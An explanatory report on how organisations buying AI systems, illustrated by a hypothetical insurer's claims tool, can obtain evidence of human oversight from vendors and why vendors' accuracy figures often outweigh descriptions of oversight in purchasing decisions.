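# Evidence about human oversight that organisations can require from AI vendors

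## How organisations buy AI, and what human oversight means

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) buy it from another company. US Senator Gary Peters said in 2023 that more than half of the AI tools in federal agencies came from commercial vendors. Local governments probably depend on vendors even more. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found that five of the seven could not develop AI themselves. The vendor is the company that sells the system, whether or not it built the underlying model. The buyer, which EU law calls the deployer, is the organisation that purchases and uses the system.

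An organisation that buys an AI system is responsible for what the system does. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, holds insurers responsible for the AI they use, whether they built it or bought it, and expects them to obtain adequate information and assurances from their suppliers (*Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, 2025). Some of that information concerns human oversight, meaning the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and stop, correct or overrule it. A vendor can promise oversight in one sentence, but how much more a buyer can learn depends on when in the purchase it asks and which company has the information.

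### An insurer and its claims system

A hypothetical insurer sells home and motor cover and receives about 100,000 claims a year. Its claims adjusters read the policy, the customer's account, the photographs and the repair estimate, then decide what to pay. The insurer wants an AI system that reads the same material and recommends paying a stated sum, refusing the claim, or passing it to a senior adjuster. The system will send small payments itself.

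In a draft questionnaire for insurers, the national association of US state insurance regulators (NAIC, 2026) calls a system "augmentation" if it suggests an answer to a person who decides, "automation" if it works without human intervention, and "support" if it supplies information without suggesting a decision. The insurer is buying augmentation for most claims and automation for the smallest.

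### From need to renewal

Published guides divide a purchase into different numbers of stages. The IEEE Standards Association uses five in its standard for government buyers, and ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, uses seven in its guidance for organisations generally. The insurer's purchase has eight.

The purchase begins when the claims department (the "business unit", in purchasing language) finds that customers wait too long for a decision and asks for a budget. ISACA advises the department to state the need as a result, such as a 20% cut in response time, and to involve IT, procurement, legal, privacy and audit staff straight away. If the department lets vendors define the problem, they will define it to fit their products.

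Procurement, the team that runs purchases, then draws up a shortlist with the claims department. They watch demonstrations and collect brochures, and vendors' accuracy figures strongly influence the shortlist. Much depends on the buyer's questions. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors did not report basic information about their systems unless asked, and one team had bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor.

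The buyer then issues a request for proposals (RFP), a document listing its requirements, and vendors reply in writing. In one of the cities, ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. Whoever designs the score sheet strongly influences the outcome in advance, because a vendor earns no points for good oversight if it isn't one of the criteria.

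In due diligence, the buyer checks the leading bidder's answers. Security staff examine how the vendor protects data, lawyers examine who pays if something goes wrong, and compliance staff examine the insurer's legal duties, including any on oversight. Their power to block a purchase varies. Some of the cities required purchases to pass IT review, while others treated the review as optional advice. ISACA urges buyers to test the system on their own cases at this stage, including bad inputs, and to check whether the override works and whether the audit log (a time-stamped record of what the system and its reviewers did) is reliable. A pilot extends this testing to a limited trial. The insurer might run the system for two months on windscreen claims from one region, while adjusters decide claims as before and compare their decisions with the system's recommendations. The claims department judges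 the outcome, and IT judges whether the product works with the existing software.

Legal staff negotiate the contract, and a senior executive or the board approves it if the sum is large enough. EIOPA makes board members responsible for the overall use of AI in an insurer and expects them to know enough about its risks. The law firm Lewis Silkin suggests board-level questions, including who owns the output and how the organisation would pause or decommission the system safely. Buyers cannot always pilot a system before they sign. The cities had to sign a contract before they could use any system behind a vendor's paywall, so they first saw it at work after they had lost most of their bargaining power. Several employees regretted the terms once harms appeared.

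During use, adjusters work with the system every day, IT monitors its performance, and compliance and internal audit check that the insurer follows the rules. At renewal, procurement and the claims department decide whether to keep the system. By then the insurer has its own records, which it didn't have when it signed the contract. Its staff are also used to the product, and its software has been adapted to work with it.

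Organisations often buy AI without going through most of these stages. In some cities, employees could buy cheap tools on a purchasing card without telling the IT department, or could adopt another government's contract unchanged. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes another route, in which a broader technology contract is renewed with AI added. A buyer who acquires AI this way may never write an RFP where they could ask about oversight.

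### Who supplies what, and who knows what

Several companies may supply parts of the system that the adjuster sees on one screen. An upstream provider trains a general model and sells access to it. The vendor builds the claims product on that model and adds instructions, insurance data and the screens. An integrator, often a consultancy, connects the product to the insurer's claims software and sets its permissions, such as the largest amount it may pay without a person's approval. The insurer provides the claims, the adjusters and the rules they follow. One company can fill two of these roles. For example, a large vendor may train its own model.

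Each party along the same chain knows different things. Suppose the insurer asks how often reviewers would catch a wrongful refusal. The upstream provider cannot see the insurer's claims. The vendor may have tested its recommendations on old claims, but it does not know how many minutes the insurer's adjusters will spend on each file. The insurer knows that but does not yet have the system. Quite possibly nobody knows the answer at the time of purchase, and a vendor who says so is being honest.

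Other gaps start further up the supply chain. In *Procure with purpose*, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation tells public buyers that vendors may be unable to share everything, because outsiders rarely get access to a model's internal workings. It advises buyers to concentrate on what the system produces in practice. It adds that if the vendor cannot give adequate assurance for a higher-risk use, the product may be unsuitable for that use even if it works well elsewhere. A vendor also cannot easily get better terms from its model provider to pass on to buyers. According to Lewis Silkin, large providers of language models rarely negotiate, though smaller suppliers' contracts are often more open to change.

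Updates also pass down the supply chain. In August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told the US regulators that a vendor's change can alter how a system behaves even when the insurer has changed nothing. He also said that when many insurers rely on the same provider, one weakness can affect them all at once.

Some vendors know the answer to a buyer's question but withhold it. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a questionnaire that US state and local governments give to AI vendors, and found that legal risk and competitive pressure shaped what vendors were willing to disclose. The nine vendor staff they interviewed included three chief executives or presidents and a marketing lead, so the person who answers a buyer's question may never have worked on the system. Buyers may want to ask, for each question,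 which company holds the information and whether the vendor has any right to obtain it. Where a supplier's intellectual property limits access to information, EIOPA expects insurers to compensate through other measures, such as contract clauses, external audits or their own tests.

### Three forms of human oversight

When Imsirovic asks insurers about AI governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. The phrase can describe quite different jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary to reduce risk. It judges the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Someone who merely happens to see the output does not meet this definition. The organisation has to give a named person the task, the training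 and the means to act.

The forms differ in what happens if that person does nothing. With **approval before an action**, the action doesn't go ahead. The insurer sends no refusal, and makes no payment above a set limit, until an adjuster has approved it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this arrangement to a gate, and practitioners call the adjuster's position "in the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks it as the strongest and slowest form of control, and says it degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

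With **monitoring and a power to intervene**, the system goes ahead unless someone stops it. The insurer's small payments go out automatically while a supervisor watches a dashboard and can halt them. Baum and Laux liken this "on the loop" position to a switch. This arrangement saves a lot of time, but it relies on vigilance, which fades, as the psychologists Parasuraman and Riley showed in 1997. It also requires real authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a formal power to pause the entire system without risk of reprisal.

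In **later review of a sample**, people check some decisions after they have reached the customer. At the insurer, a quality team reopens some closed claims each month. The team may correct individual cases, but its work mainly affects future decisions, through changed settings or retraining. The EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate and wants the sample to include different outcomes, which for the insurer means payments as well as refusals. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a small example in which tutors later read the records of students' chats with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. If the quality team checked a batch of refusals before the letters went out, Baum and Laux would class the work as monitoring with a delay, because the team could still prevent the harm.

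Baum and Laux use the legal term "human oversight" only for people who correct a process from outside, since an adjuster whose approval is compulsory takes part in making the decision. Commercial usage is looser and covers all three forms. A buyer will usually want a mixture, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends choosing according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. An agent is a system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal. No person can approve every step of a long task, so a buyer of an agent has to rely on monitoring it and reviewing what it did.

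A process described as augmentation can also become automation in practice. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to assess suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS argues that a process is in effect automated if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. The insurer's augmentation would likewise become automation, without any change to the settings, if its adjusters habitually approved whatever they saw.

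### The vendor's reviewers and the buyer's

A reviewer is a person who checks the system's outputs or actions, and may work for the buyer or the vendor. The adjusters, the supervisor and the quality team are the insurer's staff. A small team at the vendor examines samples of the system's recommendations across all its customers and uses them to correct the product. Gaube and colleagues describe similar layers of review in hospitals, where a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, while a system designer watches for declining performance over many patients and eventually retrains the model.

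The vendor can supply nearly all the evidence about its own review team, including the number of reviewers, their qualifications and workload, what they corrected and how they performed in tests. The insurer never sees these reviewers at work, so it depends on the vendor's records and on whatever right it has to inspect them. EIOPA allows insurers to outsource oversight functions, but the insurers remain responsible.

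The vendor can show that the tools for the insurer's adjusters work, meaning that the screen displays the grounds for a recommendation, an override takes effect, and the log records it. Results from another customer's adjusters are weak evidence at best of how the insurer's own will perform, because they had different training and a different caseload. Only the insurer can establish whether its own staff catch errors, and it needs the vendor's help to test them, for instance a way to slip prepared claims into the normal queue.

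### A ladder of evidence

Assurance evidence is material that lets a buyer check a vendor's claim instead of taking it on trust, though some kinds still require much more trust than others.

| Rung | Example from the insurer's purchase | What the insurer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A sales representative promises that a human is in the loop | Everything |
| Document | A written procedure names who may reject a recommendation, and when | That staff follow the procedure |
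| Record of operation | A log lists the recommendations that reviewers changed last quarter | That the log is complete, and that the unchanged recommendations were right |
| Test result | A report gives the share of planted errors that reviewers caught | That the test resembled ordinary work, and that the system has not changed since |
| Right to check for oneself | A contract term lets the insurer or its auditor inspect the logs and repeat the test | Little, provided the insurer uses the right |

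Many organisations have documents that describe human oversight but lack records showing that it happened. Imsirovic told the regulators that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice. He said he would look for an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. Most of what insurers had told him about their governance came in conversation, with little documentation to support it. Kuehnert and colleagues reached a compatible view from the vendors' side. They found that the answers in 39 completed questionnaires often lacked the detail a buyer would need, and concluded that documents work best as a starting point, followed by discussion, testing or outside evaluation.

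Evidence on a higher rung costs more, and the insurer would waste money by demanding repeatable tests for a tool that drafts polite letters. A higher rung is not always better, either, since the insurer may learn less from a test of last year's version than from last week's log. The insurer also has to secure its right to check in the contract, when it may have nothing from the vendor except claims and documents.

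## Why accuracy figures decide so many purchases

Suppose two vendors reach the insurer's shortlist. Vendor A reports an accuracy figure of 94%, meaning that its system recommended the right outcome on 94% of test claims. Vendor B reports 91% and adds two pages on how adjusters see the reasons for a recommendation and how they reject it. Everyone at the insurer can see at once that Vendor A is three points ahead, but judging the value of Vendor B's two pages takes longer, and careful people could disagree about it.

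Direct evidence that Vendor A usually wins is thin, and some of it points the other way. There is better support for the narrower claim that buyers who look into how well an AI system works are most likely to check its accuracy.

### What buyers say they look for

The most direct support comes from small polls. In Gartner's *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority*, an online poll of 70 participants, 36% named model performance and accuracy as their top priority apart from cost, 29% named integration, and 23% named privacy and security. The poll did not include human oversight as an answer. Perspective AI, a software company, asked 43 business buyers whether they would accept 10% less accuracy for 20% faster integration, and 32 refused. The company published this result on its own blog, and it shows only that these buyers valued accuracy above integration speed.

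In other surveys, buyers put other things first. The analyst firm Futurum found that they most often chose AI vendors for technical expertise (52%), followed by data handling and privacy (51%) and price (45%). Business users surveyed for a commentary in Fortune (2026) wanted tools that connect to their existing systems, and did not ask for smarter models. The Hoffman Agency, a public relations firm, surveyed 450 senior technology buyers in the UK, the US, France and Germany. *Enterprise AI buyers increase spending but demand proof* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 46% of them had more confidence in a supplier that transparently explained how its product works, while 37% said performance benchmarks raised their confidence. Most of these surveys' sponsors sell to the technology industry, and what buyers say in a survey may differ from what they do in a purchasing meeting.

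The interviews with US city employees are closer to actual behaviour. Johnson and colleagues found that cost was central, and several employees recalled turning down an AI system because it was too expensive. IT reviewers checked security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other software. Reviewers of ordinary software tend to assume that it works as intended, so they did not usually ask whether the AI system did, and accuracy figures can't have decided the purchases where nobody discussed accuracy.

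Familiarity also shapes many purchases before buyers compare figures. In HG Insights' *2026 B2B Buying Disconnect Report*, a survey of business technology buyers, 79% had heard of the product they eventually bought before they began their research, and 83% shortlisted three products or fewer. AI tools, or tools with AI features, made up 59% of their purchases.

Hospital data give a better idea of how accuracy ranks against other checks. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* includes one clinic's weighted score sheet for six vendors of software that outlines organs and tumours on scans. The clinic gave 20% of the marks to performance, 20% to data security and responsibility, 20% to billing and 5% to transparency and ethics. Human oversight was not scored separately. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record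 Systems* covers far more buyers. Among hospitals that used machine learning in 2024, 70.7% checked the accuracy of all or most of their models, 56.9% checked for bias and 58.1% evaluated or monitored models after introducing them.

Accuracy therefore seems to be one criterion among several in the purchase as a whole, but the main one when buyers assess the quality of the system's work. That still puts oversight at a disadvantage. Whether people can correct a system is also part of how well it works, so oversight competes with accuracy for the same marks and for the panel's time.

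### What directors know about AI

A board that approves the purchase sees a summary of all this, and many directors are poorly placed to question it. Deloitte's *Governance of AI* surveyed 695 directors and executives in 56 countries in early 2025, and 66% said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% the year before. Directors can sound more confident when they rate themselves. In BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), a survey of 351 chief executives and 274 directors, 75% of the directors rated their own understanding as equal to or better than their peers'. Both results can be true if the peers also know little. More than half of the chief executives BCG surveyed wanted their boards to understand better how far AI falls short of the headlines.

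Boards also have little time for the subject. The consultancy Protiviti and the recruitment site BoardProspects surveyed 772 directors and executives in late 2025 and found that 26% of boards discussed AI at every meeting (*Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*, 2026). Some of that time goes to other risks. *NACD Quarterly Survey* (Sikora, 2026) reports that attention to AI among 132 directors of public companies centred on cybersecurity in June 2026. When Deloitte asked which executives boards mainly discuss AI with, respondents named technology chiefs (72%) far more often than chief risk officers (12%). Directors therefore hear about a system mostly from the people who run the technology. Deloitte, BCG and Protiviti all sell advice to companies, so they have a commercial interest in finding boards unprepared, though the falling share in Deloitte's own figures suggests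 that it did not report only the worst results.

It is harder to establish how often boards take a vendor's word. Nada Kakabadse and Andrew Kakabadse, two governance scholars writing in Board Agenda, argue that directors hand over their judgement in stages. They rely first on the vendor's assurance that it has tested the system, then on the system's own recommendations, and finally on compliance staff who confirm that the paperwork is complete. Each step seems reasonable, but at the end nobody on the board can explain why this system was the right one. They also point out that vendors test systems to reduce their own liability, which is a different aim from the board's. They offer no data for their argument.

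The survey evidence is indirect. In the Hoffman survey, 78% of buyers said that many AI companies make claims that are hard to verify or compare. When that happened, 37% said their organisation favoured larger or more established suppliers, which means trusting reputation instead of evidence. Ncontracts, which sells vendor-management software, surveyed 173 people in financial services, and MBA NewsLink reports that 72% were only partly aware of which of their vendors used AI. Walker and Fallon Smith, writing for accountants, cite a 2024 survey by two UK financial regulators in which 46% of firms only partly understood the AI they had deployed.

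A director who knows nothing about AI can still see that 94 is more than 91.

### Why a number outweighs a description

Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, studied this kind of choice in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. They preregistered every experiment, recording their plans before collecting the data. In most of the experiments, people chose between two options, each better on one attribute. The researchers randomly chose which attribute each participant saw as a number and which in words or pictures. In 20 experiments, people shifted towards the option that was better on the numbered attribute (the other experiment tested a rival explanation). Chang and colleagues call this effect "quantification fixation".

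In one experiment, 1,000 people played the part of a manager choosing a conference venue. A committee had supposedly scored two venues from 1 to 5 for connectedness and for sustainability. One venue had 5 for connectedness and 3 for sustainability, and the other had the reverse. Half the participants saw connectedness as a number and sustainability in words such as "excellent" or "moderate". The other half saw sustainability as a number and connectedness in words. Everyone had a key that matched each word to its score, so both groups had the same information.

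People chose the better-connected venue 78.0% of the time when connectedness was given as a number, and 60.8% of the time when sustainability was. The format changed about one choice in six, although most people preferred the better-connected venue either way. The effect size (Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions) was 0.377, which is between small and medium by the usual rule of thumb.

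In another experiment, 2,000 participants decided which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance in the company and the other was more likely to stay. The experiment also measured what people chose when both attributes had the same format.

| How participants saw the two attributes | Share who promoted the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Both in words | 32.7% |
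| Both as numbers | 27.9% |
| Only the chance of advancement as a number | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying as a number | 21.8% |

The first two groups did not differ significantly, so putting everything in numbers made little difference to what people wanted, but mixing the formats did change it. The insurer also has information in mixed formats, with accuracy given as a percentage and oversight described in prose.

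Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to "comparison fluency", the ease with which people can judge a difference. Anyone can subtract 91 from 94, but two descriptions of how an adjuster rejects a recommendation cannot be compared that way. The researchers tested this explanation by making the numbers harder to compare. Participants chose between two public projects, one with greater benefit and the other more efficient. When the scores were easy to compare (75/100 against 25/100), 84.1% chose the higher-benefit project if benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% if efficiency was. When the researchers wrote the same scores as 51/68 and 23/92, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the numerical attribute no longer had an advantage.

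In a separate experiment, participants rated the attributes' importance much the same whichever one had the number, which suggests that people don't read a number as a hint that the attribute matters more. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more prone to the effect, while actual skill with numbers made no detectable difference. A purchasing panel that includes finance and technical staff may therefore be just as prone to the effect as any other panel, and could be more so.

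It is uncertain how far these results apply to professional buyers. None of the experiments involved buying AI. Most participants came from online panels and earned around 32 cents for a two-minute survey. They decided alone, usually between two options with two attributes, whereas the insurer's staff will spend weeks on a dozen criteria, argue with each other and have to justify their choice. The effect did persist when participants had money at stake, though only cents. In one experiment they hired a worker for a quiz and earned a bonus based on that worker's score. They earned 6% less when the less useful of two test results was the one given as a number.

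The researchers also designed the words and the numbers to convey the same information, so any preference for the number was a distortion. In a real purchase, an accuracy figure may well give the insurer more information than a vague paragraph about oversight, and then it deserves more weight. Professional buyers are probably subject to the same distortion, but the experiments give no estimate of its size in a real tender.

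### What people who use benchmarks think of them

A benchmark is a shared set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. AI developers publish benchmark scores widely. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. The interviewees included academic and industry researchers, product staff and policy analysts.

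All of them found benchmarks useful for comparing one model with another. A product team could see whether a new version was better than the last, and engineers looked for the mistake when a score suddenly fell. A poor score could end a project, but a good one did not guarantee that the model would be used. For academic researchers, though, a better score was often success in itself. One said that a paper that didn't beat the benchmark would not get published.

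Product and policy staff had to decide whether a model was good enough for a particular job, and knowing that it was better than another model did not settle that. One staff member who worked on safety features became nervous when colleagues called a product ready to launch because of a benchmark result. A researcher in medical AI had found that scores on multiple-choice questions did not translate well to the clinic. A chief technology officer knew of no benchmark for the kind of data his customers cared about, so his company checked its results by hand. Even the benchmarks teams had built for their own tasks were often inadequate for important decisions.

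The interviewees were happiest where the score measured almost exactly what they wanted. The usual score for speech recognition, for example, is the share of words the system gets wrong, and the system's purpose is to get the words right. Some of the insurer's tasks are similar, such as reading a registration number from a photograph. Deciding whether to refuse a claim is different because the right answer depends on the policy wording, the customer's account and sometimes a judgement that two experienced adjusters would make differently.

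Most of these 19 people built or studied AI models, and the researchers found many of them through professional contacts, so the interviews are weak evidence about ordinary buyers. The interviews are still informative because people who know the scores well use them mainly to rule models out. An insurer that ranks its finalists by accuracy trusts the figure more than many people who work with such figures every day.

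### How purchasing procedures favour numbers

Purchasing procedures favour accuracy figures even when the evaluation panel is unbiased. Evaluators have to give every criterion a numerical score, and an accuracy figure is almost a score already. To score a description of oversight, they have to invent a scale and defend it to colleagues. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that standard procedures made purchasing more efficient and guarded against corruption, which is a good reason to keep them. Benchmarks themselves have roots in the need to compare vendors fairly. They began as measures of computer hardware, Hardy and colleagues recount, and public buyers valued them for this purpose.

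Time pressure also favours accuracy figures. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* describes how groups of hospitals in England's National Health Service bought AI to help read chest scans. Each group received between four and nine tenders. Panel members scored them separately and then agreed on a winner, and several said they had received too much documentation, some of it too technical. A reader who has to skim hundreds of pages will probably remember a percentage from the summary and may miss a later paragraph about who can overrule the system.

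That paragraph may not be very good. Vendors gave thin answers in the government questionnaire, which suggests that buyers often weigh a strong-looking accuracy figure against a weak description.

Demonstrations also emphasise accuracy. Johnson and colleagues found that sales representatives strongly influenced what city staff believed AI could do, largely through demonstrations that resembled sales pitches. The vendor generally picks cases that the system gets right. To show a reviewer catching an error, the vendor would have to let its product make one in front of a customer. Few salespeople will volunteer to do this, but a buyer can ask for it.

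Marketing adds to the effect, because vendors need a quick way to stand out. In the Hoffman survey, 69% of buyers said that many AI companies sound similar. *Avoiding "shiny objects" and heeding "red flags"*, a case report on how a health system buys technology, notes that 703 new technologies were compatible with the major patient record systems in 2022 alone. A vendor can put "94% accurate" in a headline, but a fair account of when its customers' staff overrule the system, and how often they are right to, won't fit there and might put buyers off.

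Lack of expertise is perhaps the most important cause. One privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for a statistic called R-squared, which measures how closely a model's predictions follow real outcomes, but could not tell whether the answers were good. Guidance for cities deliberately left such thresholds to each city's tolerance for risk. Staff who don't know what level is acceptable can still rank vendors by their figures. They would struggle more with evidence about oversight, because judging that takes someone who understands both the system and the daily work of the people who check it. In the insurer's case that person is probably a senior adjuster, who may not be on the panel.

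### The case for accuracy figures

Accuracy should weigh heavily in the decision. On 100,000 claims a year, a system that is right 94% of the time makes 6,000 wrong recommendations, and one that is right 91% of the time makes 9,000. If the vendors' figures held for the insurer's own claims, adjusters using Vendor A's system would have 3,000 fewer errors to find each year. Good oversight cannot fully compensate for a poor system, because people who have to catch many errors will miss some of them.

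The figures are also comparable if the vendors took the same test, but often they did not. Johnson and colleagues found that vendors selling to cities reported results on their own private data because no standard tests existed for public-sector uses. Vendor A's three-point lead may only mean that its test was easier. The insurer can fix this fairly easily by giving both vendors the same 1,000 closed claims, with the outcomes removed, and counting the right answers itself.

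Buyers without research departments already run their own tests. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* describes how McLeod Health, a non-academic US health system, chose software that drafts medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. McLeod first excluded vendors over concerns about their data security, financial stability or ability to expand. Four vendors then took part in a live simulation of patient visits in general practice, medical specialties and surgery, and a 90-day pilot followed. Some of the cities also ran their own evaluations after purchase. When the vendor of one city's gunshot detection system supplied neither results nor advice on measuring them, city staff developed their own measures. Another city's chief information officer welcomed such evaluations as protection against vendors who report only their best results.

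Asking for accuracy figures can also expose a vendor that has something to hide or is unwilling to cooperate. When one city's IT director asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance, the vendor replied that it was "proprietary". City policy treated that answer as unacceptable, and she did not buy the system.

Finally, lawyers can turn an accuracy figure into a warranty, a contractual promise with a remedy if it proves false. Vendor A might promise at least 92% correct recommendations on a random sample of claims each quarter, and accept a lower fee if it falls short. Both companies can check this by counting, so they have less to dispute than if the contract promised "meaningful human control". The insurer could ask for a similar promise about the share of errors that its reviewers catch. Vendor A would have good reason to hesitate, because that share depends partly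 on the insurer's own adjusters, whom the vendor neither trains nor employs.

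## What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose both vendors improve their systems before the insurer decides. Vendor A now reports 97% accuracy and Vendor B 94%, so the gap is still three points. Each figure comes from a particular test, for which somebody chose the claims, decided what counted as a right answer and ran one version of the system. Changing any of these choices could easily move the result by more than three points. Even if both figures are right, the insurer may end up with fewer mistakes by buying Vendor B's system, because adjusters will check most of the recommendations before they take effect.

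### What counts as correct

The vendor decides what counts as correct. If a claim is worth €1,000 and the system recommends €950, one vendor may count that as correct because the system rightly recommended payment, while another may count it as an error. The answers used to score the system often come from past decisions by adjusters, who also made mistakes, so a system that repeats those mistakes is marked correct.

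Two systems with the same accuracy can make very different errors. Suppose the insurer should refuse 5,000 of its 100,000 claims and pay the rest. A system that recommends paying every claim is 95% accurate but misses all 5,000. A system that identifies all 5,000 but also recommends refusing 5,000 valid claims is 95% accurate too, and half its refusals are wrong. The insurer can tell them apart by asking for a table of errors by type, called a confusion matrix. It then has to weigh the consequences of each type itself. A small overpayment costs the insurer the amount overpaid, while a wrongful refusal can leave a family without a habitable home and lead to a complaint or a lawsuit.

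A stricter definition of "correct" also covers how the system reached its answer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that audit hospital records. In one version of the scoring, an agent succeeded only if its verdict was right and its investigation had no disqualifying defect. Under a similar rule, the insurer might count a correct refusal as an error if it cites the wrong policy clause, since the customer will read the reason in the letter.

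Buyers of agents should also ask whether the figure applies to each step or to the whole task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest calculation, in which each step is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and the chance that all *N* steps are right is *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. At 99% per step, that chance falls below one half at 69 steps. Real agents sometimes do better than this because they recover from an error, and sometimes do worse because they build on one.

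### Whether the test resembles the work

A small test gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If Vendor B's system was right on 94% of 200 claims, its true accuracy on similar claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 97%. With 1,000 claims, the range narrows to roughly 92% to 95%. Even then, the insurer ought to refuse only about 50 of the claims, which is too few to measure precisely how often the system gets those wrong.

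A large test can still mislead if it uses the wrong cases. Workado, a US company, claimed in its advertising that its tool for judging whether a person or an AI system had written a text was "98 percent" accurate. It applied that figure to all types of text from generative AI programs, according to the Federal Register (2025). In April 2025, the FTC (Federal Trade Commission), which acts against misleading advertising in the United States, alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose content, slightly better than a coin toss.

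The company also said it had developed the tool with blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The complaint alleged that the company had trained the model only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT (Inside Global Tech, *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations*, 2025). The tool presumably did better on academic writing, but most of its customers were checking other kinds of text. The insurer would run a similar risk if a vendor trained and tested its system on motor claims, then sold it for home claims as well.

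Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's final order, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates to 28 August 2025, prohibits Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. Any buyer can ask a vendor for the evidence behind its advertised accuracy figure before signing.

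An older case shows how far an accuracy figure can fall at a new site. Epic, whose patient record software many US hospitals use, supplied a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The researchers measured how often it gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not, where guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert setting they studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning hospitals should do before they use the model. The health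 news site STAT reported that Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

Public benchmarks are open to the same doubt. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI published four new benchmark reviews in October 2026, and graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed. It could not grade four others because they came with too little information. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

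Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single index, and one overall score can hide uneven abilities. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, it trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer versions of both models and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. The two newer versions lead the index, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

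Hong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 led an October round of 11 tasks, averaging 65% each. Their index scores were also close, but did not show how far both models fell short of what Epoch expects from its staff. The tasks all come from one organisation, so a buyer still has to try the models on its own work.

### Who ran the test, and on which product

A vendor that tests its own product can choose the cases, the scoring rule and the result it publishes. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement*. A hallucination is a statement an AI system has made up. Both limits equal 1 in 100,000, so the definitions of "critical" and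 "severe" matter a great deal.

Very low error rates are also hard to prove. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 summary in 100,000 contains a severe hallucination, someone would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find none. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, which is enough to draw such a sample. At the advertised rate, fewer than 54 of those 5.4 million would contain a severe hallucination.

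A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's software picks summaries at random for checking, a second AI system flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews the flagged ones. If Pieces calculated its rate this way, the rate leaves out every hallucination that the second system missed. A buyer could look for missed hallucinations by having physicians read a random sample of the summaries that the second system passed.

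The Texas Attorney General's Office investigated Pieces, whose product was in use at at least four major Texas hospitals, and accused it of making deceptive claims about accuracy. Pieces settled in 2024 and said it had signed in good faith to advance discussion of oversight and regulation. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that Pieces paid no money but accepted stricter requirements on its future marketing. As far as accounts of the settlement show, the state did not publish a corrected rate that hospitals could use instead.

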